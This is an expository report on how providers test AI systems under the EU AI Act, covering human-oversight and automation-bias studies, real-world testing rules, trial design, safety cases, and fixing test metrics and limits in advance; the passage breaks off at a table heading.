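The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

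One group of professionals decided without AI advice. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used them and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led professionals to choose against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

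Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Biased advice can therefore do harm even if no one follows it blindly, because slightly influencing many decisions is enough to change who gets the jobs.

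Everyone in the third group had received a clear warning, and the advice still shifted their choices. This matters because a provider might prefer warnings for being cheap. No group used the discriminatory AI without a warning, so the warning may have helped a little. The incentives were also unusual, since the professionals risked nothing by discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that reviewers may not act on a bias even when they notice it.

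EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded from an experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient. Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found more hopeful results in real recruitment. It analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggested candidates and then searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those produced by the AI alone or recruiters alone.

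Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, often depending on how difficult the search seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups differed, which may explain part of the advantage. Unlike in the Commission's experiment, Jobindex hid the candidates' names, photographs and gender, and recruiters could add people the AI had overlooked instead of only choosing between two candidates. A provider of a screening program could test each of these features as a possible risk control.

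### Two layers that fail together

Engineers often multiply the miss rates of two protective layers to estimate how often both will miss. Without any control, the emergency-call system misses 8% of urgent calls. Suppose a dispatcher also listens to every call, and dispatchers working alone miss 10% of urgent calls. If the errors were independent, the system and the dispatcher together would miss 0.8% of urgent calls, or 4 of the 500 in the test.

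They are unlikely to be independent, because a whispering or unusually calm caller is hard for both to recognise. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(dispatcher misses, given that the system missed)

Suppose dispatchers working alone miss 50 of the 500 calls, including 16 of the 40 that the system misses. When they also see the system's "not urgent" rating, they miss 30 of those 40.

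| Situation | Dispatcher misses, of the system's 40 misses | Urgent calls missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4 | 0.8% |
| The same calls are hard for both | 16 | 3.2% |
| The dispatcher also sees the wrong verdict | 30 | 6.0% |

With a 4% limit, the multiplied figure would make the control look five times better than necessary, when it actually fails. The table also helps the provider choose a remedy. Hiding the verdict until the dispatcher has made a judgment would save 14 calls, but the other 16 need a different fix, such as retraining the system on whispering callers. To learn this, the provider has to test dispatchers on the same calls with and without the verdict, because a single test of the finished arrangement would yield only the 6% figure.

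Real reviewers have shown an even stronger dependence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

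Wrong suggestions and wrong readings coincided in 0.30 × 80.2% = 24% of those 40 cases. If the inexperienced readers had kept their usual error rate of 20.3%, the figure would have been 0.30 × 20.3% = 6%. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so these percentages don't carry over to clinics. Wrong suggestions will probably still make wrong readings more likely there, though how much will vary.

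Improving the AI can also weaken human oversight. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have more reason to leave the work to a better AI, so the best joint result may require a less accurate system. A provider that retrains its model should therefore repeat the test with users, because dispatchers may not catch the same share of the remaining errors as before.

Tests can compare versions of an oversight control as well as thresholds. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two cues. The cues were the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors. Doctors who saw the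 cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is promising for a cheap control, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial can't show which cue helped. If it was the traffic light, the improvement came partly from a second layer of AI, which may err on the same cases as the first.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for a legal requirement to test human oversight. Article 9's testing rules don't mention oversight separately, but they cover it indirectly, because testing must ensure compliance with the other requirements, which include human oversight. A provider that relies on human review to make the residual risk acceptable would also struggle to justify that judgment without testing the reviewers.

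### Real-world tests under Article 60

Article 9(7) of the EU AI Act makes real-world testing optional, and Article 60 sets the terms for it. The provider must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law excludes approval by silence, so an overstretched authority could approve a plan without reading it.

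The test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining the need. Qualified people must oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The provider must report any serious incident, then fix the problem at once or else suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for any damage under the ordinary liability rules.

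People who take part must give informed consent. Under Article 61, the provider must first tell them about the nature and aims of the test and the inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data.

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before release, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A real-world test doesn't count as a release if the provider meets all the conditions, so the provider can try an unfinished system with real users before the system complies with every requirement for the market. If the test lasts more than twelve months, the provider loses this protection and may have released a non-compliant product.

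The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 from the sensitive areas of Annex III to products such as medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for products covered by a separate list of laws, including those on vehicles and trains.

The conditions suit some systems much better than others. A company testing a program that screens job applicants can ask them for consent, and a recruiter can reconsider a rejected application until the job is filled. But the applicants who consent may differ from those who don't. If applicants with gaps in their employment history tend to refuse, the test will include few of the cases that matter most.

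A live test in which the system decides which emergency callers wait would be very hard to fit under Article 60, because callers can't read a consent form and nobody can undo the harm a delay causes. The article makes an exception to consent only for law enforcement, and only if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. If police tested facial recognition on passers-by under this exception, they presumably couldn't stop someone because of a false match.

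The other route is a regulatory sandbox, which Article 57 describes as a controlled environment where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The authority helps shape the test, whereas under Article 60 it mainly approves or refuses a finished plan. A sandbox would therefore be the better place to work out how to test an emergency-call system safely. Providers in some countries may have to wait, because countries now have until 2 August 2027 to get a national sandbox running, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

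### Silent running, staged introduction and randomised trials

In silent running, the system processes real cases alongside existing practice, but nobody sees its outputs. In a staged introduction, a few sites use the system first and others follow if the results are good. In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases, people or sites get the system.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
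|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Error rates on the real mix of cases | How people react to the outputs |
| Staged introduction | Practical problems, changes in working habits, severe harms | Whether the system caused a change in results |
| Randomised trial | The effect of the system on decisions and outcomes | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Silent running is a good first step for the emergency-call system. Dispatchers answer calls as they always have, and the provider later compares the system's verdicts with what happened. The test matches the operational profile because whispering and second-language callers appear as often as they do in real use. Wrong verdicts pose no risk to callers, although the system still processes their calls. It is unclear whether callers count as participants who must consent under Article 60, so the provider should settle this with the authority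 first. Because dispatchers don't see the verdicts, silent running can't test option B or any other control that relies on review.

A staged introduction does include the dispatchers. Suppose one control room adopts the system in March and misses fewer urgent calls in June than it did in January. The improvement may be due to the system or to the end of the flu season. If several control rooms will take part, the provider can draw lots to decide when each one starts, then compare the rooms that have the system with those still waiting. This makes the staged introduction a randomised trial at little extra cost.

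A trial needs many cases to detect a modest improvement. Suppose dispatchers miss 5% of urgent calls without the system and 4% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 urgent calls

A control room with 10,000 urgent calls a year would take about 16 months to supply enough calls for both groups. That is longer than Article 60 allows, so the provider would need at least two control rooms. If one missed call in 20 leads to serious harm, a trial that counted serious harms would need about 141,000 urgent calls per group. The provider would have to measure missed calls or waiting times instead and estimate the harm from those.

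Randomising individual calls could also make the comparison less reliable, since using the system on some calls may change how a dispatcher listens on the others. Randomising whole shifts or control rooms avoids much of this problem but requires even more calls. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers the design of trials in which people use an algorithm repeatedly, as dispatchers would.

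Trials in live practice can contradict laboratory findings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether specialists copied a chatbot's assessments of their patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error, because nobody could responsibly plant one in a real patient's file. A provider therefore needs controlled tests to measure how reviewers handle errors, as well as live trials to see how they normally work.

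### How earlier tests have compared with results in use

A well-known cautionary example is a model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

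Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A later study at the same university also found that the original model did little better than chance when researchers counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Some of its apparent performance came from data that reflected doctors' suspicions. Running the model silently at a few hospitals could have revealed both problems before any doctor saw an alert, if someone had recorded when doctors became suspicious.

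Andrew Bean and a team led from Oxford tested three chatbots on medical scenarios, both on their own and with people using them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of the chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

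Users often left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the several a chatbot gave. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real people, so tests with them didn't predict the problem. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking for missing details. That could narrow the gap between the chatbots' results alone and their results with real users. A provider would have to test with real users again to find out, because even the 2024 models did very well when tested alone.

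A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* suggests that skipping such tests can lead to recalls. Of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the US regulator, 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no record of clinical validation. The link may not be entirely causal. Publicly traded companies made roughly half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so commercial pressure or wider use could explain part of the pattern. Recalls also include only faults that someone noticed. Still, many of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical test has a reasonable chance of finding.

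Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 tested AI at the product level, pairing specialist testers with organisations that were using 17 generative AI applications. Hardly any of the organisations had suitable test data, and people had to help create realistic cases. The testers also found that checking only the final output was sometimes not enough, and recommended checking intermediate steps too. In the emergency-call system, one such step would be the transcript. If the transcript is wrong for callers with a strong accent, a better threshold won't help much.

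### The objection that live tests expose people to untested risks

A live test can harm the people the testing duty is meant to protect. Recital 141 of the Act calls for guarantees such as consent because real-world tests may affect individuals, but emergency callers cannot give consent.

The usual reply is that without a live test, the first people exposed to an unknown risk are those affected by the release. Suppose a flaw in the system doubles the share of urgent calls missed from 5% to 10%. In a trial with 300 urgent calls, the system would miss about 30 instead of 15. At a 5% miss rate, that many misses would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The provider could then stop the trial, after about 15 extra misses and probably one serious harm. If it instead released the system to 20 control rooms that each handle 10,000 urgent calls a year, the flaw would cause 10,000 extra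 misses and about 500 serious harms in a year.

This reply holds only if the provider would otherwise release the system and if safer tests, such as running it on recordings, couldn't have found the flaw. The provider should therefore test the system on recordings first, then test dispatchers in a training room, then run the system silently, and consider a live test only for what remains uncertain. It should also decide in advance how many misses would make it stop.

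The design of the live test can remove much of the remaining risk. An extra dispatcher could take the calls that the system flags, while everyone else answers calls in the usual order. Urgent callers whom the system flags would then get help sooner, and those it misses would wait no longer than they do now. This test would show whether the flags speed up help, but not what happens when dispatchers begin to neglect unflagged calls. The provider can study that neglect in the training room with planted errors. If it can't show there that dispatchers still catch enough of these errors, it has no good case for letting the system decide who waits.

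## What transfers from safety-critical engineering

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had to justify releasing systems that could kill people, and many proposals for testing AI borrow their methods. The reasoning is an argument from analogy:

1. These industries have reached low accident rates.
2. Their testing and assurance practices helped them do so.
3. The conditions that made those practices work also hold for AI.
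4. AI providers should therefore adopt the practices.

The best evidence for low accident rates comes from airliners, which have about one fatal accident in several million flights. Nuclear power is harder to judge because serious accidents are too rare to give a stable rate. Assurance practices plausibly helped, but nobody can say how much each one contributed, because over the same decades airlines also got better engines, trained pilots in simulators and shared reports of near misses.

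Most of the disagreement is about whether AI meets the conditions that older safety engineering methods relied on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes those conditions. Engineers wrote precise specifications, searched systematically for hazards, and could expect the same input to produce the same output. They could also divide a claim about a whole aircraft into claims about its parts. By contrast, the developers of a large AI model discover much of what it can do only after training it.

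The contrast with traditional safety engineering is a matter of degree. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the field already dealt with human operators, chance failures and conditions that drift over time. Some of its practices may therefore carry over better than others.

### Grading rigour by severity

Safety engineers put more effort into the functions whose failure would do the most harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

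| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or all the time: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

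Suppose a factory has a dangerous fire once in ten years, and its owner will accept an undetected one once in 5,000 years. The fire detector can then fail in at most one fire out of 500, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware because they know how often relays and sensors wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return. For software, IEC 61508 therefore uses the safety integrity level to determine which development methods to recommend and how strongly.

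In civil aviation, engineers assign software one of five design assurance levels according to the worst effect of its failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under the software standard DO-178C, a developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

Grading only works if engineers judge the worst effect correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, flight control software on the 737 MAX, as "major" rather than catastrophic in normal flight because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. Unwanted activations then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI provider that expects a human reviewer to catch errors could underrate a hazard in the same way.

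The other assumption is that stricter methods leave fewer dangerous faults. The traditional methods apply to written code, so there is little reason to expect this of them for a learned component. Even if a developer met every objective for the code that runs a neural network, the network could still fail to detect people carrying umbrellas.

A provider can therefore keep the ranking by severity and the target failure rate, but it needs other methods for reaching the target. Tests alone could show that the factory's detector meets its target, since detecting about 1,500 representative fires without a miss would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 500. At the strictest levels, reliability testing is too limited to show that a system meets its target.

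Grading would also be useful under the AI Act, which applies the same testing rules to a component in an infusion pump and a program that scores exams. However, the engineering scales are based on deaths and injuries, so the provider of a program that screens job applicants would have to define its own classes of harm. For example, it could rank the loss of one interview below rejection by every employer that uses the program.

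### Tracing each requirement to a test

If an infusion pump must stop when the flow rate is too high and no nurse has confirmed it, engineers write this as a software requirement, link the requirement to the code that fulfils it, and link both to a test. They record the links in both directions so that they can easily spot requirements without a test and code that no requirement calls for.

Tracing assumes that someone can write requirements detailed enough that a component meeting all of them is safe. This is feasible for the pump, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they can put into explicit requirements. Developers usually rely on training data to fill this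 gap, which works poorly for rare events such as accidents.

The links from requirements to tests carry over well. A provider can attach a set of test images to the requirement "recognise pedestrians in any upright pose" and can see at once when a requirement has no tests. Tracing a network's weights back to requirements mostly doesn't work, because the weights don't divide into parts that each serve one requirement. An engineer therefore can't find an unwanted function by looking for weights that serve no requirement. The provider has to search for unwanted behaviour with tests based on hazards and misuse.

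### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases.

The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car brakes safely for pedestrians on rural roads in daylight", and divides it into claims about the camera, the detector, the brakes and the driver. The writer keeps dividing until test results or other evidence can support each claim directly. Bloomfield and colleagues add a "side claim" to each step to justify why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.

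This method assumes that the list of hazards is reasonably complete and that combining safe components produces a safe system. Both assumptions are less certain for learned components. For example, a filter placed after a detector may reject exactly the people the detector identified correctly. The method also assumes that the evidence stays valid, but retraining can invalidate it.

Bloomfield and colleagues try to bring such doubts into the case itself by asking its writers to look for two kinds of "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a test in which the detector overlooked road workers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as finding that every test video shows sunny weather. The writers must answer each defeater or admit that some doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that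 combining the remaining doubts into a single level of confidence is still a research topic.

### Four adaptations for machine learning

AMLAS, the method from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, adapts the safety case to machine learning. It has six stages: defining the component's role in safety, writing its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it in the system. Each stage ends with a template for the corresponding part of the safety argument. Developers must carry out at least one verification activity for each of the model's safety requirements and keep the verification data away from the people who train the model.

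AMLAS deals mainly with models trained in advance on labelled examples. It relies on domain experts or regulation to set the acceptable level of risk, so a provider can follow all six stages and still not know how many errors are acceptable. AMLAS is voluntary guidance. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations for health care.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements the car industry's standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448). Under its approach, a network that works as built but gives a wrong answer has a performance insufficiency rather than a broken part. Engineers look for the conditions that provoke the error, then change the data, the model or the surrounding system. It also covers safety requirements, verification, the safety argument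 and monitoring after release. As a "publicly available specification", it is provisional, and ISO must eventually make it a full standard or withdraw it.

For industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control a machine that conventional technology keeps safe, and to develop a safety function. It also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, can cover it with additional measures, or cannot cover it with any known measures.

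Conventional protection around an AI system, such as the mechanical guard on the press, is probably the easiest idea to carry over. Engineers can specify, trace and test the guard by existing methods, however the AI component behaves. But this kind of protection does not help the provider of a screening program, because no simple device can recognise an unfair rejection.

TR 5469 is a technical report without binding requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will have them. According to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for the same three uses, to be read together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the series will apply to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and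 was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". The applicant defines the AI component's operating domain, derives data requirements from it, then trains and verifies the model. The applicant also verifies the converted version that will run on the aircraft, since conversion can change the model's outputs. These steps replace part of the evidence that engineers used to get from the code. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. A later proposal was planned to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

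None of these four documents is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following them gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

### A pedestrian detector from hazard to test

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took SMIRK, an emergency braking system, through all six stages of AMLAS. They built it for a driving simulator and warn against using it in a real car. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not.

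At a workshop, the engineers identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, who could die, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a harmless object. That braking can also be fatal, and the driver can't counteract it. The engineers limited the operating domain to rural roads on clear days, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK's pedestrian detector must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues adapted many of the requirements from a study of pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues. The 93% figure comes from an example requirement in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it, but they did not derive it from an acceptable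 number of injuries.

The simulator produced images of eight human figures, in 616 scenarios each, and of five geometric shapes that stood for harmless objects. The engineers trained the detector on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid out of training and used them for verification.

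In internal tests, the detector recognised pedestrians very well but produced false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit. The engineers had expected this and planned a filter that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. They compared four minimum distances for the filter and chose to switch it off below 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

*Verification.* Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 new images, with and without the filter.

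| Images | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 metres | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 165 | 2,927 |
| Construction worker missed, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman missed, all distances | 74 | 87 |
| Child missed, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The detector exceeded the limit on false detections (0.21%) without the filter. The engineers judged that it met every requirement once the filter was added, because the 2,927 misses were still only about 3% of the images within 50 metres.

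The filter nevertheless seems to do more harm than good. It removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where a car has the least time to brake. The benefit was also smaller than it looks, because about half of the original false detections were children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and for whom the car should brake.

The construction worker accounted for more than nine in ten of the extra misses. The results list him under male pedestrians, but he is the only adult man in the verification images. The filter was trained on images of three people in ordinary clothes and probably rejected him because his clothes were different. Borg and colleagues' log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the worker, even though construction workers may be among the people a driver is most likely to meet on a rural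 road.

Different criteria could have led to a different control. According to the published figures, a filter that worked only beyond 50 metres would have added no misses and left about 180 false detections, or 0.11% of images, which is just over the limit. The engineers could also have trained the detector on construction workers. The development images they used to choose the filter's minimum distance contained no construction workers, so their comparison could not have revealed the problem.

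Traceability also didn't ensure that a requirement matched the test linked to it. The requirement was that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses the pedestrian no more than once. The test allowed up to 3% of sequences to break this rule instead of 1%. With the filter, 2.3% did, so the detector passed the test but failed the requirement as written. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

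At the installation stage, the engineers reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions for the whole system to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25, and it didn't brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. Two of the 25 ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. Both collisions counted as passes because the criterion was that the car started to brake.

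The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, none of which ended in a collision. The engineers reran each scenario with slightly different values, and these runs also passed, but a pass here means only that the car started to brake. These results are weak evidence that the misses are harmless. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as harmless, so a single rejection could prevent the car from braking at all. If that happened in 4% of encounters with the worker, eight independent tests would miss the problem about 72% of the time.

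These results show that a developer can complete every stage of AMLAS, test every requirement and still choose a control that makes the more likely victims less safe. The method ensured that the evidence existed, but drawing the right conclusion from it depended on the limits and on which groups the engineers looked at closely. The results come from a simulator with three figures in the verification set, so they don't show how a real car would treat real workers.

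### A risk score of 0.18

The same weakness can appear in a single step of a safety case. Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with an AI system for process analysis. The system's risk score, based on tests and field data, is 0.18, which is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. That conclusion follows only if the score and the threshold have properties that the example leaves out.

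The risk score must measure harm on a meaningful scale. If a score of 0.18 is the share of outputs with any error, it doesn't show how often someone gets hurt. If it is a likelihood multiplied by a severity rating, the ratings must be proportional to the harm. A scale that rates a death 1 and a bruise 0.2 makes five bruises count as much as one death.

The score must also not hide a serious risk in an average. Four hazards scoring 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60 average 0.18, although the last is far above the threshold.

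Whether a score shows that the system meets the threshold also depends on the number of test cases. If 9 of 50 cases went wrong, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.29, which is too high to show that the system meets the threshold. If 90 of 500 went wrong, the failure rate is the same, but the bound is about 0.21, which is low enough.

Finally, the organisation needs a reason for setting the threshold at 0.25, and it must have set it before seeing the result. Even then, a provider whose system scored below the threshold would still have to make an easy design improvement under the AI Act.

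Lee and colleagues recognise most of this elsewhere in the paper, where they ask developers to declare in advance how they will combine several measures, to carry the uncertainty through the calculation, to examine the worst case and to justify the threshold. Their review of 112 studies also found that safety cases for AI often underspecify the criteria for acceptability. The illustration is simplified, but a provider that copied it would skip the conditions that make the reasoning valid.

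Lee and colleagues' longer case study has similar gaps. A government body replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The researchers conclude that the new arrangement is no worse, but if the percentages count bids, the difference is less than half a bid. They then compare the 2.8% itself with a limit of 5%, although they had introduced that limit as the largest acceptable difference between the two arrangements, and they give no reason for choosing it. Because they measured agreement, the test can't detect a bias that the AI and the human reviewer share.

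### Whether safety cases reveal doubt or hide it

Supporters of safety cases would reply that anyone can find these gaps because the reasoning is written down. If the developers had reported only that the system passed its tests, the gaps would have stayed hidden. Similarly, outsiders can see what the filter did to the construction worker because SMIRK's developers published their requirements, data and results.

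Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Because their task is to show that a system is safe, they tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known evidence for this view is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another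 30% unclassified.

The bias shows in the safety case's rating of a fuel system leak as improbable, which meant one or two in the life of the whole fleet. An earlier military inquiry into the crash had counted about 40 leaks a year. The people who prepared the safety case could have discovered this without a better method, by checking the maintenance records for evidence against their own claim.

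Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can give false reassurance, but weak evidence that engineers would do better without one. An inquiry examines the safety case that failed, and nobody counts the accidents that other safety cases prevented. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

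Bloomfield and colleagues propose defeaters, which serve the same purpose, and also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The counter-case is probably the better protection against bias if someone other than the original author writes it, since the people who wrote the Nimrod case could have listed a few harmless defeaters and dismissed them all.

The benefits of openness are also hard to get in practice. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. The project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. A company with a real product has stronger reasons to keep its doubts out of a document a court might read.

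A provider can test its own reviewers without settling this debate in general. Before they read the safety case, it can give them a copy with a few planted faults, such as a test limit looser than the requirement, a group missing from the results or an average that hides one large risk. If the reviewers approve the copy, their approval of the real safety case is weak evidence that it is sound.

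## Who tests, what is recorded and when tests are repeated

Reviewers of a safety case can tell whether a test limit was loosened only if they know what the limit was before the test. To judge the result, they also need to know who ran the test, which version of the system they tested, and what the provider has changed since.

### Fixing metrics and limits in advance

Article 9(8) rules out choosing metrics and thresholds after seeing the results. A provider that did so could pass a bad system without falsifying anything.

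Suppose the emergency-call system's true miss rate is exactly 4%, and the provider wants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 4%. The system should then pass at most 5% of the time. But the provider could define a miss in three defensible ways: a call the system never flags, doesn't flag within 30 seconds, or doesn't flag before a dispatcher answers. It could also include all calls, or leave out silent calls, poor recordings or calls on which the experts disagreed. That makes 12 versions of the metric. If the true miss rate were exactly 4% on each version and the 12 results were independent, the system would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of passing at least one. The versions share most of their calls, so the real chance is between 5% and 46%.

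Changing the limit after the test can do even more damage. A system that misses 5% of urgent calls in actual use has an 18% chance of passing a test on 500 urgent calls with a limit of 4%. If the provider is willing to raise the limit to 5% after seeing the result, the chance of passing rises to 55%.

The simplest remedy is to name one metric and one limit before the test. A provider that wants to keep all 12 versions open can instead divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which requires about 99.6% confidence on each. A test that allows no failures then needs about 80% more cases.

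Providers can still explore the results in ways they hadn't planned. The high miss rate among second-language callers, for instance, appeared only in a breakdown by group. A provider can act on an unwelcome finding like this at once, but it should confirm a favourable one, such as very good performance in one subgroup, on new calls before relying on it.

Outsiders can't tell from a test report when the provider chose its criteria. The provider can prove the date by giving the test plan to someone else before the test, or by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.

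### Four degrees of independence

| Who tests | What this protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
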